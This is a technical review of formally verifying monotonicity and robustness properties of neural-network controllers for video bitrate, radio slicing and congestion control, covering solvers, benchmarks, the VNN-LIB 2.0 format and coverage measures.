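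Zangooei and colleagues found that splitting the inputs worked better for their queries. A plausible reason is that the merged Pensieve network has at most 50 inputs but 1,792 ReLU nodes. They also used the inequalities on the outputs to tighten the bounds inside the network, and extended Alpha-Beta-CROWN to do this while splitting inputs. In the three-action example, the condition that action 2 wins at x implies x ≥ 0.6, which removes 60% of the range before the first split. The 2023 encoding would not have allowed this, because neither winning action was known in advance. Fixing the pair of winning actions therefore makes the queries acceptable to more solvers and gives those solvers inequalities they can use to tighten the bounds.

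A solver can check a network only if it supports the network's operations. Pensieve's network first processes its six groups of inputs separately, and Marabou does not support the operation that divides the input. Only Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN could check this network.

### Controllers with continuous actions

Aurora, the sending-rate controller, draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output, rather than using argmax to choose from a list of actions. The original network used the hyperbolic tangent activation function, which many verification tools cannot handle, so Zangooei and colleagues checked a retrained version with ReLU nodes.

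For such controllers, diffRL compares the two means directly. If the action should rise with some input, the query asks for x and s such that

mean at x − mean at x + s > d.

This is a single linear condition on the outputs of the two copies, so one query covers the whole property. Robustness takes two queries, one for each direction. The paper's example of such a condition has the inequality reversed. It tests whether two means exist that differ by *at most* d, which is trivially true when s is zero. A search for violations must look for a difference greater than d.

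An expert can also limit the first mean to a region that matters. For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues look for a mean of at least 0.25 in the first run and at most −0.25 in the second. The standard deviation is fixed at 0.5. If the means are exactly 0.25 and −0.25, the probability of drawing a positive action in the first run and a negative one in the second is

Φ(0.25 / 0.5)² ≈ 0.69² ≈ 0.48,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The paper uses this formula but gives the result as about 40%.

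A proof about means also does not guarantee the property for the actions themselves, because they are drawn at random. If the mean is 0.25 in both runs, the property holds for the means, but there is still a 21% chance that the first action is positive and the second negative.

Controllers that choose at random from a list of actions are harder to check because softmax, the function that turns their outputs into probabilities, is not piecewise linear. diffRL does not cover this case.

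### What current solvers can handle

Developers of verification tools compare their programs every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, with 25 benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 individual problems. Alpha-Beta-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. Marabou did not compete, so the results do not show how it compares with the current leaders. Several of the competing tools, including Alpha-Beta-CROWN, use Gurobi for some of their computation.

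The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. By that measure the larger Pensieve network, with 103,174, looks easy. But the number of parameters means little without the set of inputs that a query covers:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Inputs covered by a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | small changes to one image |
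| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | regions of flight situations |
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the entire state space |

Of the benchmarks, cersyve comes closest to a symbolic property in its coverage, but its networks are at least 25 times smaller than the larger Pensieve network. Success on huge image networks is therefore weak evidence that a solver can compare two runs of a controller over wide ranges.

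Even small neighbourhoods can be too hard for a solver to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of Alpha-Beta-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Of 60,000 checks, each limited to 1,000 seconds, 2,994 ran out of time. For one network, 14% of the checks did. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but leaves more ReLU nodes undetermined, which makes the same property harder to verify. This supports the view that undetermined nodes affect difficulty more than network size alone.

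Hardware may matter too. Most tools in the competition, including Alpha-Beta-CROWN, ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Zangooei and colleagues report only an Intel server processor for their experiments. A faster machine might resolve some of the queries that they could not resolve in 600 seconds.

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an UNSAT answer is harder to check. Two benchmarks therefore test whether the tools answer correctly. One contains counterexamples that ordinary search methods struggle to find, and the other consists of logical puzzles with known answers.

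Rounding causes further trouble, because many solvers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with limited precision. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample as proof of a violation only if it met every condition, with no tolerance, when they ran the network themselves. If the outputs missed a condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's UNSAT answer. This could happen to a diffRL counterexample close to a tie.

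### A standard format for two runs

Most tools read queries in a common format called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so anyone comparing two runs of a network had to merge two copies of it into one first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects to this workaround for two reasons. The solver cannot detect that the two halves are the same network, so it cannot reuse results from one half for the other. The merged file also differs from the network that actually runs.

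Version 2.0 supports queries with several networks and lets the user declare that one is equal to another. Roy and colleagues name monotonicity and global robustness as uses for this feature. In the new format, the query for the three-action controller looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network run1
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output L real [3]))
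(declare-network run2
  (equal-to run1)
  (declare-input Z real [1])
  (declare-output K real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= Z[0] X[0]) (<= (- Z[0] X[0]) 0.01)))
(assert (and (>= L[2] L[0]) (>= L[2] L[1])))
(assert (and (>= K[0] K[1]) (>= K[0] K[2])))
```

X and Z are the two inputs, and L and K are the outputs of the two runs. The second assertion limits the shift, and the last two specify the forbidden pair. The word "real" means the solver can ignore rounding.

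Tools have begun to support the new version. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both formats, and most tools could read most of the new files. Four benchmarks in the additional track existed only in version 2.0. One of them, with 50 problems on 31 networks, concerns monotonicity in ACAS Xu. PyRAT's developers say they extended the tool, which came third, to handle several networks and the relations between their inputs.

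The competition's NN4Sys benchmark for computer systems, which comes from NN4SysBench, also includes comparisons of two runs. It has five networks that choose video bitrates and four that estimate how many rows a database query will return. For both applications, some requirements take two inputs and specify that the larger input must produce the larger output. NN4SysBench existed by 2024, so diffRL may not have been the first tool to check whether a bitrate controller follows a trend. However, the NN4Sys networks have a single output, so a solver can compare the two results directly, as diffRL does for Aurora. The list of forbidden pairs is necessary for Pensieve because it has six competing outputs.

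## What did symbolic checks find in three controllers?

Zangooei and colleagues tried diffRL on three controllers and found violations in all of them. They wrote three properties for each controller, two about monotonicity and one about robustness. In every check a feature could shift by at most ε = 0.01, and each solver had 600 seconds per query.

| Controller | What it decides | Inputs | Networks checked | Forbidden change |
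|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | video bitrate, 6 levels | 25 | two sizes, each at six stages of training | 3 levels or more |
| CMARS | share of radio capacity, 15 or 30 levels | 19 | four | 8 or 16 levels or more |
| Aurora | change in sending rate, continuous | 9 | one | from a clear increase to a clear decrease, or the reverse |

The number of unsafe queries measures how many different forbidden changes can occur, but not how often they occur. One change may be possible only in a tiny part of the input space, and another in a large part of it.

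### Pensieve on narrow and wide ranges

Two of Pensieve's three properties are monotonicity properties, and the third is robustness. *Capacity Utilization* forbids a large drop in bitrate when measured throughput rises. *Rebuffering Avoidance* forbids a large drop in bitrate when the buffer level rises, so that Pensieve is roughly as cautious with little video in reserve as with a lot.

Zangooei and colleagues varied how much of each feature's operational range a check includes, from 60% to 100%. At 60%, a check leaves out the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of every range, so a feature that runs from 0 to 1 can only take values from 0.2 to 0.8. For Rebuffering Avoidance, this removes the emptiest buffers, where a wrong decision is most likely to interrupt playback. A safe result at 60% or 80% therefore doesn't cover some of the states where the property matters most.

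For Capacity Utilization, the solvers settled most queries at 60% to 80% coverage, and the share of unknown results grew towards 100%. The other two properties followed the same pattern. These are the results for both networks at the end of training, after 150,000 steps, in the order safe / unsafe / unknown:

| Property | Per-feature coverage | Larger network (103,174 parameters) | Smaller network (27,142 parameters) |
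|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffering Avoidance, 6 queries | 80% | 3 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Rebuffering Avoidance, 6 queries | 100% | 2 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 5 |
| Robustness, 12 queries | 80% | 6 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 2 / 8 |
| Robustness, 12 queries | 100% | 4 / 2 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 10 |

The source chart omits zeros, so the smaller network's two zeros are inferred. Any violation in the middle 80% of the ranges also lies within the full ranges. Over the full ranges, the smaller network must therefore have at least one unsafe query for Rebuffering Avoidance and at least two for robustness, which fits the printed pairs "1, 5" and "2, 10".

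At 60% coverage, five of the six Rebuffering Avoidance queries and ten of the twelve robustness queries were safe for both networks. Widening the ranges turned many of these answers into unknowns rather than proven failures, so we can't tell whether Pensieve behaves worse near the edges or the solvers only needed more time there.

Both trained networks violate both properties, even at 80% coverage. The remaining safe answers are still useful because each one rules out a particular jump in bitrate for every state in the range.

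### Results during training

Zangooei and colleagues saved both Pensieve networks before training and after 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and 150,000 steps. Capacity Utilization alone required six queries at each of five levels of coverage for each saved version, or 180 queries per network. At ten minutes per query, one solver could need up to 30 hours to run those 180 queries.

The larger network started with many unsafe results for Capacity Utilization. The share of safe results increased during training, which suggests that Pensieve learned to follow throughput even though its reward did not specify this trend. A few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe later in training.

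Such reversals can happen because training changes weights that affect decisions in many states. An update may raise the reward on the simulated connections Pensieve has just trained on while changing its decision in a state it has never visited. The reward does not reflect this change, but a solver that searches the whole range can find it. A proof therefore applies only to the exact weights the solver examined, so an operator who keeps training a controller has to verify it again.

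More training also does not always produce more safe results. For Rebuffering Avoidance over the full ranges, the smaller network had three safe queries, one unsafe and two unknown before training, and at most one safe query at the end. For robustness, the number of safe queries fell from six to at most two.

A network with random weights is useless for streaming video, but its decisions may vary little from state to state, which makes large jumps rarer and proofs easier. Zangooei and colleagues say that networks later in training can have more complex borders between actions, which are harder for solvers to resolve. At 80% coverage, the smaller network had at most two unknown results for robustness before training and eight at the end. The number of safe queries is therefore a poor measure of progress without the reward and the number of unknowns.

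### What a smaller network gains

The smaller Pensieve network has about a quarter of the larger one's parameters and half its ReLU nodes, but it earned nearly the same reward during training. Checks of Capacity Utilization returned about 45% fewer unknown results for the smaller network. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that a smaller network can be much easier to verify without performing worse.

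The results for the other properties are less favourable to the smaller network. At the end of training and at 80% coverage, the solvers left 11 of 18 queries on Rebuffering Avoidance and robustness unknown for the smaller network, but only 6 for the larger one. The smaller network did better at earlier stages, particularly at 60% coverage, where the solvers settled nearly every query. But operators deploy the final network, and at that stage the advantage of the smaller size depends on the property.

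Zangooei and colleagues report only one sequence of saved networks for each size. Separating the effect of size from chance differences between training runs would require several runs at each size.

### CMARS and a jump from 3 units to 29

Mobile operators can divide a network into *slices*, each serving a group of users with similar needs. A service-level agreement for each slice states the performance the operator has promised. CMARS decides how many blocks of radio capacity a slice receives and tries to use as few as possible while meeting the agreement.

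Its 19 inputs include recent violations of the agreement, the signal quality of the slice's users, the remaining capacity and the demand from other slices. The demand inputs include the number of connected devices, such as sensors, and the average traffic of users with constant and variable bitrates.

One monotonicity property, *Contention-Aware Allocation*, forbids a large increase in a slice's allocation when the other slices need more. The other, *Channel Compensation*, forbids a large decrease when the signal gets worse, because each block then carries less data, so the slice needs more blocks for the same service.

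The most striking counterexample violates robustness in a network with two hidden layers and 30 actions. No input changes by more than 0.001, a tenth of the permitted shift, but the allocation jumps from 3 units to 29, a change of more than 80% of the available capacity. The slice is almost idle in this state, with little traffic, few active devices and no recent violations of its agreement. Giving it 29 units would leave almost nothing for the other slices.

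A second counterexample comes from the two-layer network with 15 actions. The queues are about half full, many devices are active, and the slice has had recent violations. CMARS allocates 9 units, but it allocates only 1 after the inputs shift by at most 0.01 each. The output for 9 units falls from 0.705 to −0.018, a drop of about 0.72, so the output must be very steep here. If one input alone caused the drop, the output's average slope with respect to that input would be at least 72.

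An earlier version of CMARS had a similar weakness. In their 2023 workshop paper, Zangooei and colleagues checked a network with a single hidden layer and found that a change of 0.0001 could shift the allocation by 16 of 30 units. Because this was a different network, such jumps do not seem to be limited to one training run.

Zangooei and colleagues say that the counterexamples to the two monotonicity properties describe rare but meaningful situations that "appear to be underrepresented in the training data". They do not report how often such situations occurred in training or whether the exact input combinations can arise in a live network.

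### Depth and number of actions

Zangooei and colleagues checked four CMARS networks, with two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons and with 15 or 30 actions. The table gives the results for robustness, again as safe / unsafe / unknown:

| Network | Queries | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-Beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 actions | 56 | 12 / 13 / 31 | 42 / 14 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 8 |
| 3 layers, 15 actions | 56 | 0 / 41 / 15 | 0 / 24 / 32 | 0 / 17 / 39 |
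| 2 layers, 30 actions | 210 | 110 / 1 / 94 | 208 / 2 / 0 | 208 / 2 / 0 |
| 3 layers, 30 actions | 210 | 169 / 4 / 37 | 189 / 4 / 17 | 186 / 2 / 22 |

The chart omits zeros here too, but for the three-layer network with 15 actions, only this reading fits the description in the text. Marabou's numbers for the two-layer network with 30 actions add up to 205 instead of 210, and the paper does not explain the difference.

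With 15 actions, the three-layer network did much worse than the two-layer one. At least 73% of the robustness queries were unsafe for the three-layer network, compared with a quarter for the two-layer one, and no solver could prove any query safe for the three-layer network. It also did worse on both monotonicity properties. Gurobi found 7 of 28 queries unsafe for each property on the two-layer network, while Marabou found 19 and 20 unsafe on the three-layer one.

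With 30 actions, depth made little difference to the number of violations, which rose from two to four for robustness and stayed at one for each monotonicity property. But the deeper network again left more queries unresolved. These results support Zangooei and colleagues' conclusion that adding layers doesn't necessarily make a controller safer, but they don't show that it makes a controller less safe, because only one network was trained for each combination of depth and number of actions.

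It is also unclear why the networks with 30 actions did so much better than those with 15. The tolerance is about half of the action range in both cases, so a looser requirement does not explain the difference.

For the two-layer network with 30 actions, Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN both settled all 210 robustness queries, and only two were unsafe. One concerns the jump from 3 to 29 units. The other most likely concerns the same jump in reverse, since two nearby states can usually swap roles. Every other jump of 16 units or more is impossible for shifts of up to 0.01 within the ranges the solvers examined. An engineer would therefore have only one faulty pair of actions to investigate.

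### Different properties, same jumps

For the two-layer network with 15 actions, Gurobi found 7 violations of Contention-Aware Allocation, 7 of Channel Compensation and 14 of robustness. The robustness count equals the sum of the other two, which is not a coincidence.

A violation of Contention-Aware Allocation is a large rise in allocation after a small shift in the demand of other slices. The robustness property permits the same shift but forbids the rise, so this pair of actions also violates robustness. A violation of Channel Compensation is a large fall, which robustness also forbids. The 7 rises and 7 falls therefore account for all 14 robustness failures, and letting all inputs vary together added no new forbidden pairs of actions. The two-layer network with 30 actions shows the same pattern, with one violation of each monotonicity property and two of robustness.

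The three failed properties thus partly describe the same jumps. This also holds for Pensieve. In the results for the larger network at the end of training, each robustness number is exactly twice the corresponding number for Rebuffering Avoidance.

This agreement could also result from how the queries handle ties. They count a tie as a win for either action, and the monotonicity properties allow a shift of zero. Suppose a controller correctly switches from 300 directly to 4300 kbps when throughput reaches 0.50. At exactly 0.50, the outputs for these two bitrates are tied. The query for a drop from 4300 to 300 kbps then has a solution with no shift, because the first copy of the network counts as choosing 4300 kbps and the second, with the same input, counts as choosing 300. The solver would report a monotonicity violation even though the bitrate only rises as throughput increases.

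If this happened in the experiments, any border between two distant actions would produce violations in both directions, which would explain the matching counts. Genuine violations could also produce matching counts, because a border in 19 dimensions can curve so that raising one input crosses it in either direction. Running the network on each reported pair of inputs would show whether the violations are genuine. Requiring a small minimum shift would exclude most ties.

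The safe results and the finding that robustness fails remain valid in either case. Where the regions for two distant actions meet, there are normally real states on both sides that differ by less than 0.01. The jumps from 3 to 29 and from 9 to 1 are both counterexamples to robustness. It is unclear how many of the monotonicity violations reflect a response in the wrong direction.

### Aurora at 70% and 100% coverage

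Aurora draws each action *a* from a normal distribution around its network's output. If *a* is positive, it multiplies the sending rate by 1 + α*a*, where α is a constant. If *a* is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − α*a*. For example, with α = 0.1, an action of 0.25 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an action of −0.25 exactly reverses this.

Zangooei and colleagues checked a version of Aurora with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Its inputs are the latency ratio, the latency gradient and the share of packets that the receiver acknowledges, each for the last three steps. Eliyahu and colleagues used ten steps, but Aurora's developers found that two performed about as well.

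The monotonicity properties cover improvements in network conditions. If the receiver acknowledges a larger share of packets, or if latency falls towards its minimum, Aurora should not switch from raising its rate to lowering it. A switch in either direction violates robustness.

A switch counts only if the means are far enough from zero. Means of 0.01 and −0.01 have different signs but lead to almost the same behaviour, because the randomness in the drawn actions outweighs the difference between the means. Zangooei and colleagues therefore set the threshold μ at 0.25, half the standard deviation. Even if both means were zero, the first action would be positive and the second negative 25% of the time. At the threshold, this probability is about 48%. The 40% stated in the paper's text would correspond to a threshold of about 0.17.

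The results differ sharply between the two levels of coverage:

| Property | 70% of each range | 100% of each range |
|---|---|---|
| More packets acknowledged | safe with all three solvers | unsafe with Gurobi, unknown with the others |
| Lower latency | safe with all three solvers | unsafe with Gurobi, unknown with the others |
| Robustness | safe with all three solvers | unsafe with Gurobi, unknown with the others |

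Since there are no violations when all nine inputs lie in the inner 70% of their ranges, every violation involves at least one input in the outer parts. Normal operation could lie mostly in those outer parts. Suppose the acknowledged share can run from 0 to 1 and the check, as in the Pensieve experiments, leaves out equal parts at both ends. The 70% check then covers values from 0.15 to 0.85, so it leaves out every connection that loses fewer than 15% of its packets. A healthy connection has an acknowledged share close to 1 and a latency ratio close to its minimum.

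The unsafe results are also harder to interpret than they appear in the table. The constraints that Zangooei and colleagues list for Aurora allow some pairs of means that both raise the rate, so an unsafe result may not be a reversal, and the paper gives no input values or means for these results. The safe results still hold, because the constraints cover every true reversal except means of exactly 0.25 and −0.25.

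### Three solvers with different strengths

No solver was best for every controller. Gurobi was the only one to settle all queries for both two-layer CMARS networks, and the only one to reach an answer for Aurora over the full ranges. On the three-layer CMARS network with 15 actions, Marabou found 41 robustness violations, compared with 24 for Gurobi and 17 for Alpha-Beta-CROWN. On the three-layer network with 30 actions, Gurobi proved the most queries safe and found as many violations as Marabou.

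Zangooei and colleagues write that Marabou found "up to 30% more violations" than Gurobi on the three-layer network with 15 actions. Marabou found 17 more violations than Gurobi's 24, which is an increase of 71%. Those 17 are 30% of all 56 queries. They also write that Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query for the three-layer network with 30 actions, but their chart lists 22 unknown results for robustness and 11 for each monotonicity property. The statement does match the chart for the two-layer network with 30 actions.

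Marabou could not read the Pensieve networks, which left two solvers. On the larger network, only one of them solved about 60% of the resolved Capacity Utilization queries, while the other timed out. On the smaller network, the share was about 35%. A single solver would therefore have missed, on average, 30% of the answers for the larger network and about 18% for the smaller one.

These differences fit how the solvers work. Gurobi does well when few ReLU nodes are undetermined, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN when its bounds are tight. On most of the CMARS networks, Alpha-Beta-CROWN proved more queries safe than Marabou but found fewer violations.

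Running several solvers side by side is simple, since any definite answer settles a query. It also provides a check on the solvers, because if one returns safe and another unsafe for the same query, at least one must be wrong. The CMARS totals are consistent with the solvers never contradicting each other. For the two-layer network with 15 actions, for instance, the 13 violations that Marabou found and the 10 that Alpha-Beta-CROWN found could all be among the 14 that Gurobi found.

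The tools could rank differently with other settings, another machine or a longer time limit. Zangooei and colleagues ran Gurobi on 28 threads and extended Alpha-Beta-CROWN for their queries, but used Marabou with its default settings.

### Repairing a controller after a violation

A counterexample gives an engineer two concrete inputs to examine. The engineer can add similar states to the training scenarios, train for longer, or write a rule that overrides the controller in such situations. Zangooei and colleagues recommend the first option and suggest several others, but they did not repair any of their three controllers.

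Retraining is harder without labels, because a counterexample to a two-run property does not show which of the two actions was wrong. For CMARS, 3 units may be right for the nearly idle slice and 29 wrong, but someone has to judge this or let the controller try both in a simulation starting from that state. Alternatively, training could penalise large differences between actions in neighbouring states. This tends to make a controller smoother but does not prove the property, so a solver still has to check the result. The solver also has to repeat the queries that were safe before, since retraining can make those properties fail.

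*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* describes a test of retraining with counterexamples. Whenever the controller fails a check, the verification tool supplies corrections, as an expert would, and the controller learns to follow them. In the games Frozen Lake, where a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes to marked squares, this reduced training episodes by up to 70% and improved success rates. Unsafe moves in such games are much easier to define than a wrong share of radio capacity.

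*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) brings verification into training from the start for Orca, a network controller that adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. A conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, proposes a window, and Orca's neural network multiplies it by 2²ᵃ, where the network's output *a* lies between −1 and 1. The network can therefore shrink the window to as little as a quarter or enlarge it up to fourfold.

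Orca had weaknesses similar to those of the controllers above. When Yang and colleagues added random noise of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca sometimes kept the window small even though the delay was low, which left much of the connection unused. In a separate test without noise, TCP Cubic computed a window above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50.

During training, C3 calculates an interval guaranteed to contain all of the network's outputs for a given range of inputs. It then measures how far this interval extends beyond the permitted outputs and includes that distance in the reward. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. An update that lowers the upper end to 0.7 still leaves the property unproven, but it improves the reward because the interval is closer to the permitted range. A yes-or-no check would give the same result before and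 after the update, so training would have little to learn from.

The new controller, trained with a performance property, reduced 95th-percentile queueing delay (the delay that only 5% of measurements exceed) by up to 78% compared with Orca while using a similar amount of bandwidth. Compared with TCP Cubic alone, the reduction was up to 84%. A second controller, which Yang and colleagues trained with a robustness property, withstood worst-case noise much better than Orca and still performed well on average. They have since developed the method further as *Canopy*.

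All of these percentages are best cases. The proofs also do not cover the whole operational range. C3 varies only the features that a property mentions over an interval and keeps the others at concrete values, and Yang and colleagues claim certificates for large parts of the input space, not all of it. Their results show that training against a verifier can improve a network controller without lowering its average performance, but they do not show that it would remove the violations that diffRL found.

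Another option is to build the network so that it cannot violate monotonicity. If every weight on the paths from an input to an output is zero or positive, raising that input cannot lower the output, because ReLU never turns a larger sum into a smaller value. For Aurora, which has a single output, this would guarantee that the mean never falls when the receiver acknowledges more packets. But the restriction limits what the network can learn, and other inputs may need weights of either sign.

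For Pensieve and CMARS, making each output monotonic does not guarantee a monotonic decision. Suppose the outputs for 300 and 4300 kbps are 1.0 and 1.1, and higher throughput raises them to 1.5 and 1.2. The requested bitrate then falls from 4300 to 300 kbps. A designer could avoid this by having the network compute one monotonic score and dividing its range into six intervals, one for each bitrate. Zangooei and colleagues mention monotonic networks as a possible remedy but do not test one, so it is unclear how much reward such a controller would lose.

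## How much coverage is gained, and how can it be measured?

Zangooei and colleagues write that symbolic properties provide "substantially broader coverage than point properties". In their experiments, however, they set the coverage before each run by choosing how much of each feature's operational range the query includes, from 60% to 100% for Pensieve and either 70% or 100% for Aurora. The percentage is how much of each range they asked the solver to check, so it would be the same if every query had timed out.

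They also ran no point checks on the three controllers. Their claim follows from the form of the property, because a query over a wide range includes more states than a query over a small box inside it. They did not test the separate question of how much more a symbolic check proves for the same effort, and how many more faults it finds. Their statement that the CMARS counterexamples are "difficult to uncover through point-based analysis" is also untested.

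They come closest to a comparison in an illustration with two inputs, one between 0.3 and 1.5 and the other between 1.0 and 3.5. Three point checks each cover a square with sides of 0.2, so together they cover 4% of the area, while the symbolic check covers all of it. However, the symbolic check allows no change of action between nearby inputs, so only a constant controller could pass it. A controller with the actions shown at the three points, which are 0, 4 and 1, would fail.

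### From shares of each feature to a share of the space

A query that includes a share c of each of n features includes cⁿ of the input space. The table compares this volume coverage with the box of one point check with ε = 0.01, which spans 2% of each range:

| Setting | Features | Volume coverage | One point check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 70% | 9 | 4% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Pensieve, 80% | 25 | 0.4% | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁴⁰ |
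| Pensieve, 60% | 25 | 0.0003% | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 8 × 10³⁶ |
| Pensieve, 80%, six inputs fixed | 19 | 1.4% | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Pensieve, 60%, six inputs fixed | 19 | 0.006% | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 10²⁸ |

The last two rows are more realistic for Pensieve because they hold the six inputs for the available bitrates constant. Even in these rows, a check that covers 80% of each feature's range leaves out more than 98% of the space. To include half of the space, a check would have to cover about 96% of each range.

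The gain over point checks is still very large. The 60% check of Pensieve covers about 10²² times as much as a million non-overlapping point checks.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the solvers returned so many more unknown results at full coverage. Going from 80% to 100% widens each range by only a quarter, but with 19 free inputs it makes the space about 69 times larger.

Volume is a poor guide to how useful a proof is, because any proof that fixes even one continuous input covers a set of inputs with zero volume. Dethise and colleagues' proof about 1200 kbps fixes four throughputs, so the set it covers has zero volume. The same is true of the Aurora properties that set packet loss to exactly zero, even though connections without losses are common.

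### What the reduced ranges leave out

A check that covers the middle 80% of each measurement's range excludes any state with even one measurement in the lowest or highest tenth of its range.

Trimming can matter a lot for Pensieve's previous-bitrate input, which has only six possible values, from 300 to 4300 kbps. The outer tenths of that range lie below 700 and above 3900 kbps. If Zangooei and colleagues trimmed this input like the others, the 80% check excludes every state in which the previous segment had the lowest or highest bitrate. It would then miss every decision after the first for a viewer who streams the whole film at 4300 kbps or at 300 kbps. The 60% check would also exclude 750 kbps. Trimming the range of the remaining-segments input also excludes the beginning and end of each video.

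All of Aurora's violations involve at least one measurement from the ends of the ranges, where network conditions are very good or very bad. With nine features, states with at least one such measurement make up 96% of the space.

With only two settings for Aurora, 70% and 100%, the violations could begin just outside the 70% box or only at the edge of the full one. Further runs, for example at 85% and then at 77.5% or 92.5%, would narrow this down. An engineer could also start from the 70% box and restore one end of one feature's range at a time, which takes 18 variants for nine features. If the property failed when the highest acknowledged shares were restored, the fault would affect connections with little packet loss, which are common. If it failed only at latencies that the operator never sees, the operator could exclude them from the operational range and might keep a proof for the rest.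 This search would miss a fault that requires two extreme measurements at once.

### How unknown results limit coverage

A property holds only if every query is safe, so one undecided query leaves it unproved for the whole range. Rebuffering Avoidance remained unproved for both fully trained Pensieve networks even at 60% coverage, where five of six queries were safe. Pensieve's percentages only describe how much the solvers searched, unlike Aurora's 4%, which is a volume with a proof.

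Each query checks one kind of jump across the whole input range, so the share of safe queries is not a share of the input space. If three of six queries are safe, three kinds of jump are impossible everywhere in the range, and the other three may be possible anywhere in it.

We can still compute a share of states from safe queries if we know which pairs they concern. If the solver has ruled out every forbidden jump that starts from a given action, the property holds at every state where the controller chooses that action.

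The two-layer CMARS network with 30 actions, for example, has only two unsafe pairs for robustness. These start from at most two different actions, so robustness holds at every state in the examined range where CMARS chooses one of the other 28. If recordings showed that CMARS chose the two problematic actions in 11% of its decisions, the proof would cover the remaining 89%, even though the property as a whole is false. For the larger Pensieve network over the full ranges, only 4 of 12 robustness queries were safe. These can prove robustness for at most three of the six bitrates, and possibly for none.

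A timeout can also hide partial progress. Alpha-Beta-CROWN may have discarded most of the input range before time runs out, but it still reports "unknown". Adding up the volume of the discarded parts would measure this progress.

### The share of recorded states that are robust

Another approach is to ask how often a controller is robust in the states it meets. Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters*, did this for controllers that adjust the use of resources in data centres. They drew a sample of states from the training data and ran a point check at each one. The robustness score is

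number of states proved robust / number of states sampled.

Selected features could change by up to 5%, and any change of action counted as a violation. Four controllers trained about a week apart scored between 98.0% and 99.0%. Five controllers trained on different workloads scored between 96.1% and 98.6%, and the two with the highest rewards had the lowest score. These two also became unstable as the permitted change grew, which measuring reward alone would not have shown.

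Zangooei and colleagues list this work among methods without formal guarantees. The score does lack a formal guarantee over all states, because it is a statistical estimate from a sample. But each state counted as robust has been proved robust. Chakravarthy and colleagues used DeepPoly, which computes outer bounds on the network's outputs. These bounds can be too loose to prove that a robust state is robust, so the score tends to be too low.

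Small differences between scores can be due to chance. With a sample of 1,000 states, a score of 99% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the true values behind scores of 98.6% and 99.0% could easily be the same.

The paper also reports a monotonicity score, which is the share of recorded sequences with steadily rising inputs for which the computed limits on the action rise too. Scores ranged from 83.6% to 95.9%. One version of the definition is satisfied if only the lower limit rises, so limits of 1 to 5 followed by limits of 2 to 3 would pass, although the action could fall from 5 to 3. A stricter version in the same appendix requires each upper limit to be no higher than the next lower limit, which proves that the action does not fall.

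### The volume of violating inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the *violation rate* as the number of inputs that violate a property divided by the number of inputs the property applies to. It treats inputs as points on a very fine grid, so the rate is effectively the share of the range's volume that violates the property.

Their exact method uses a solver to check whether a range contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. If the range contains both, the method halves it and checks each half in the same way. It continues until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces to get the violation rate. For a small test network with two inputs, this took 234 minutes and gave a rate of 20.78%. For networks with five and ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. Such long running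 times are expected because the counting problem is #P-complete, the counting equivalent of NP-complete.

Marzari and colleagues also developed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It finds some violations by sampling, splits the range so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After several splits, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, and doubling that count once per split gives an estimate for the whole range. The method repeats this t times, lowers each estimate by a factor of 2^β and keeps the smallest. The probability that the result is above the true rate is then at most

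2^(−βt).

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Running the same method on the safe inputs gives an upper limit. For one ACAS Xu network, the method took four hours to place the violation rate of one property between 2.35% and 5.22%. The paper gives a confidence of at least 99% for such intervals, but that applies to each limit separately, so the chance that both are right is only guaranteed to be at least about 98.4%.

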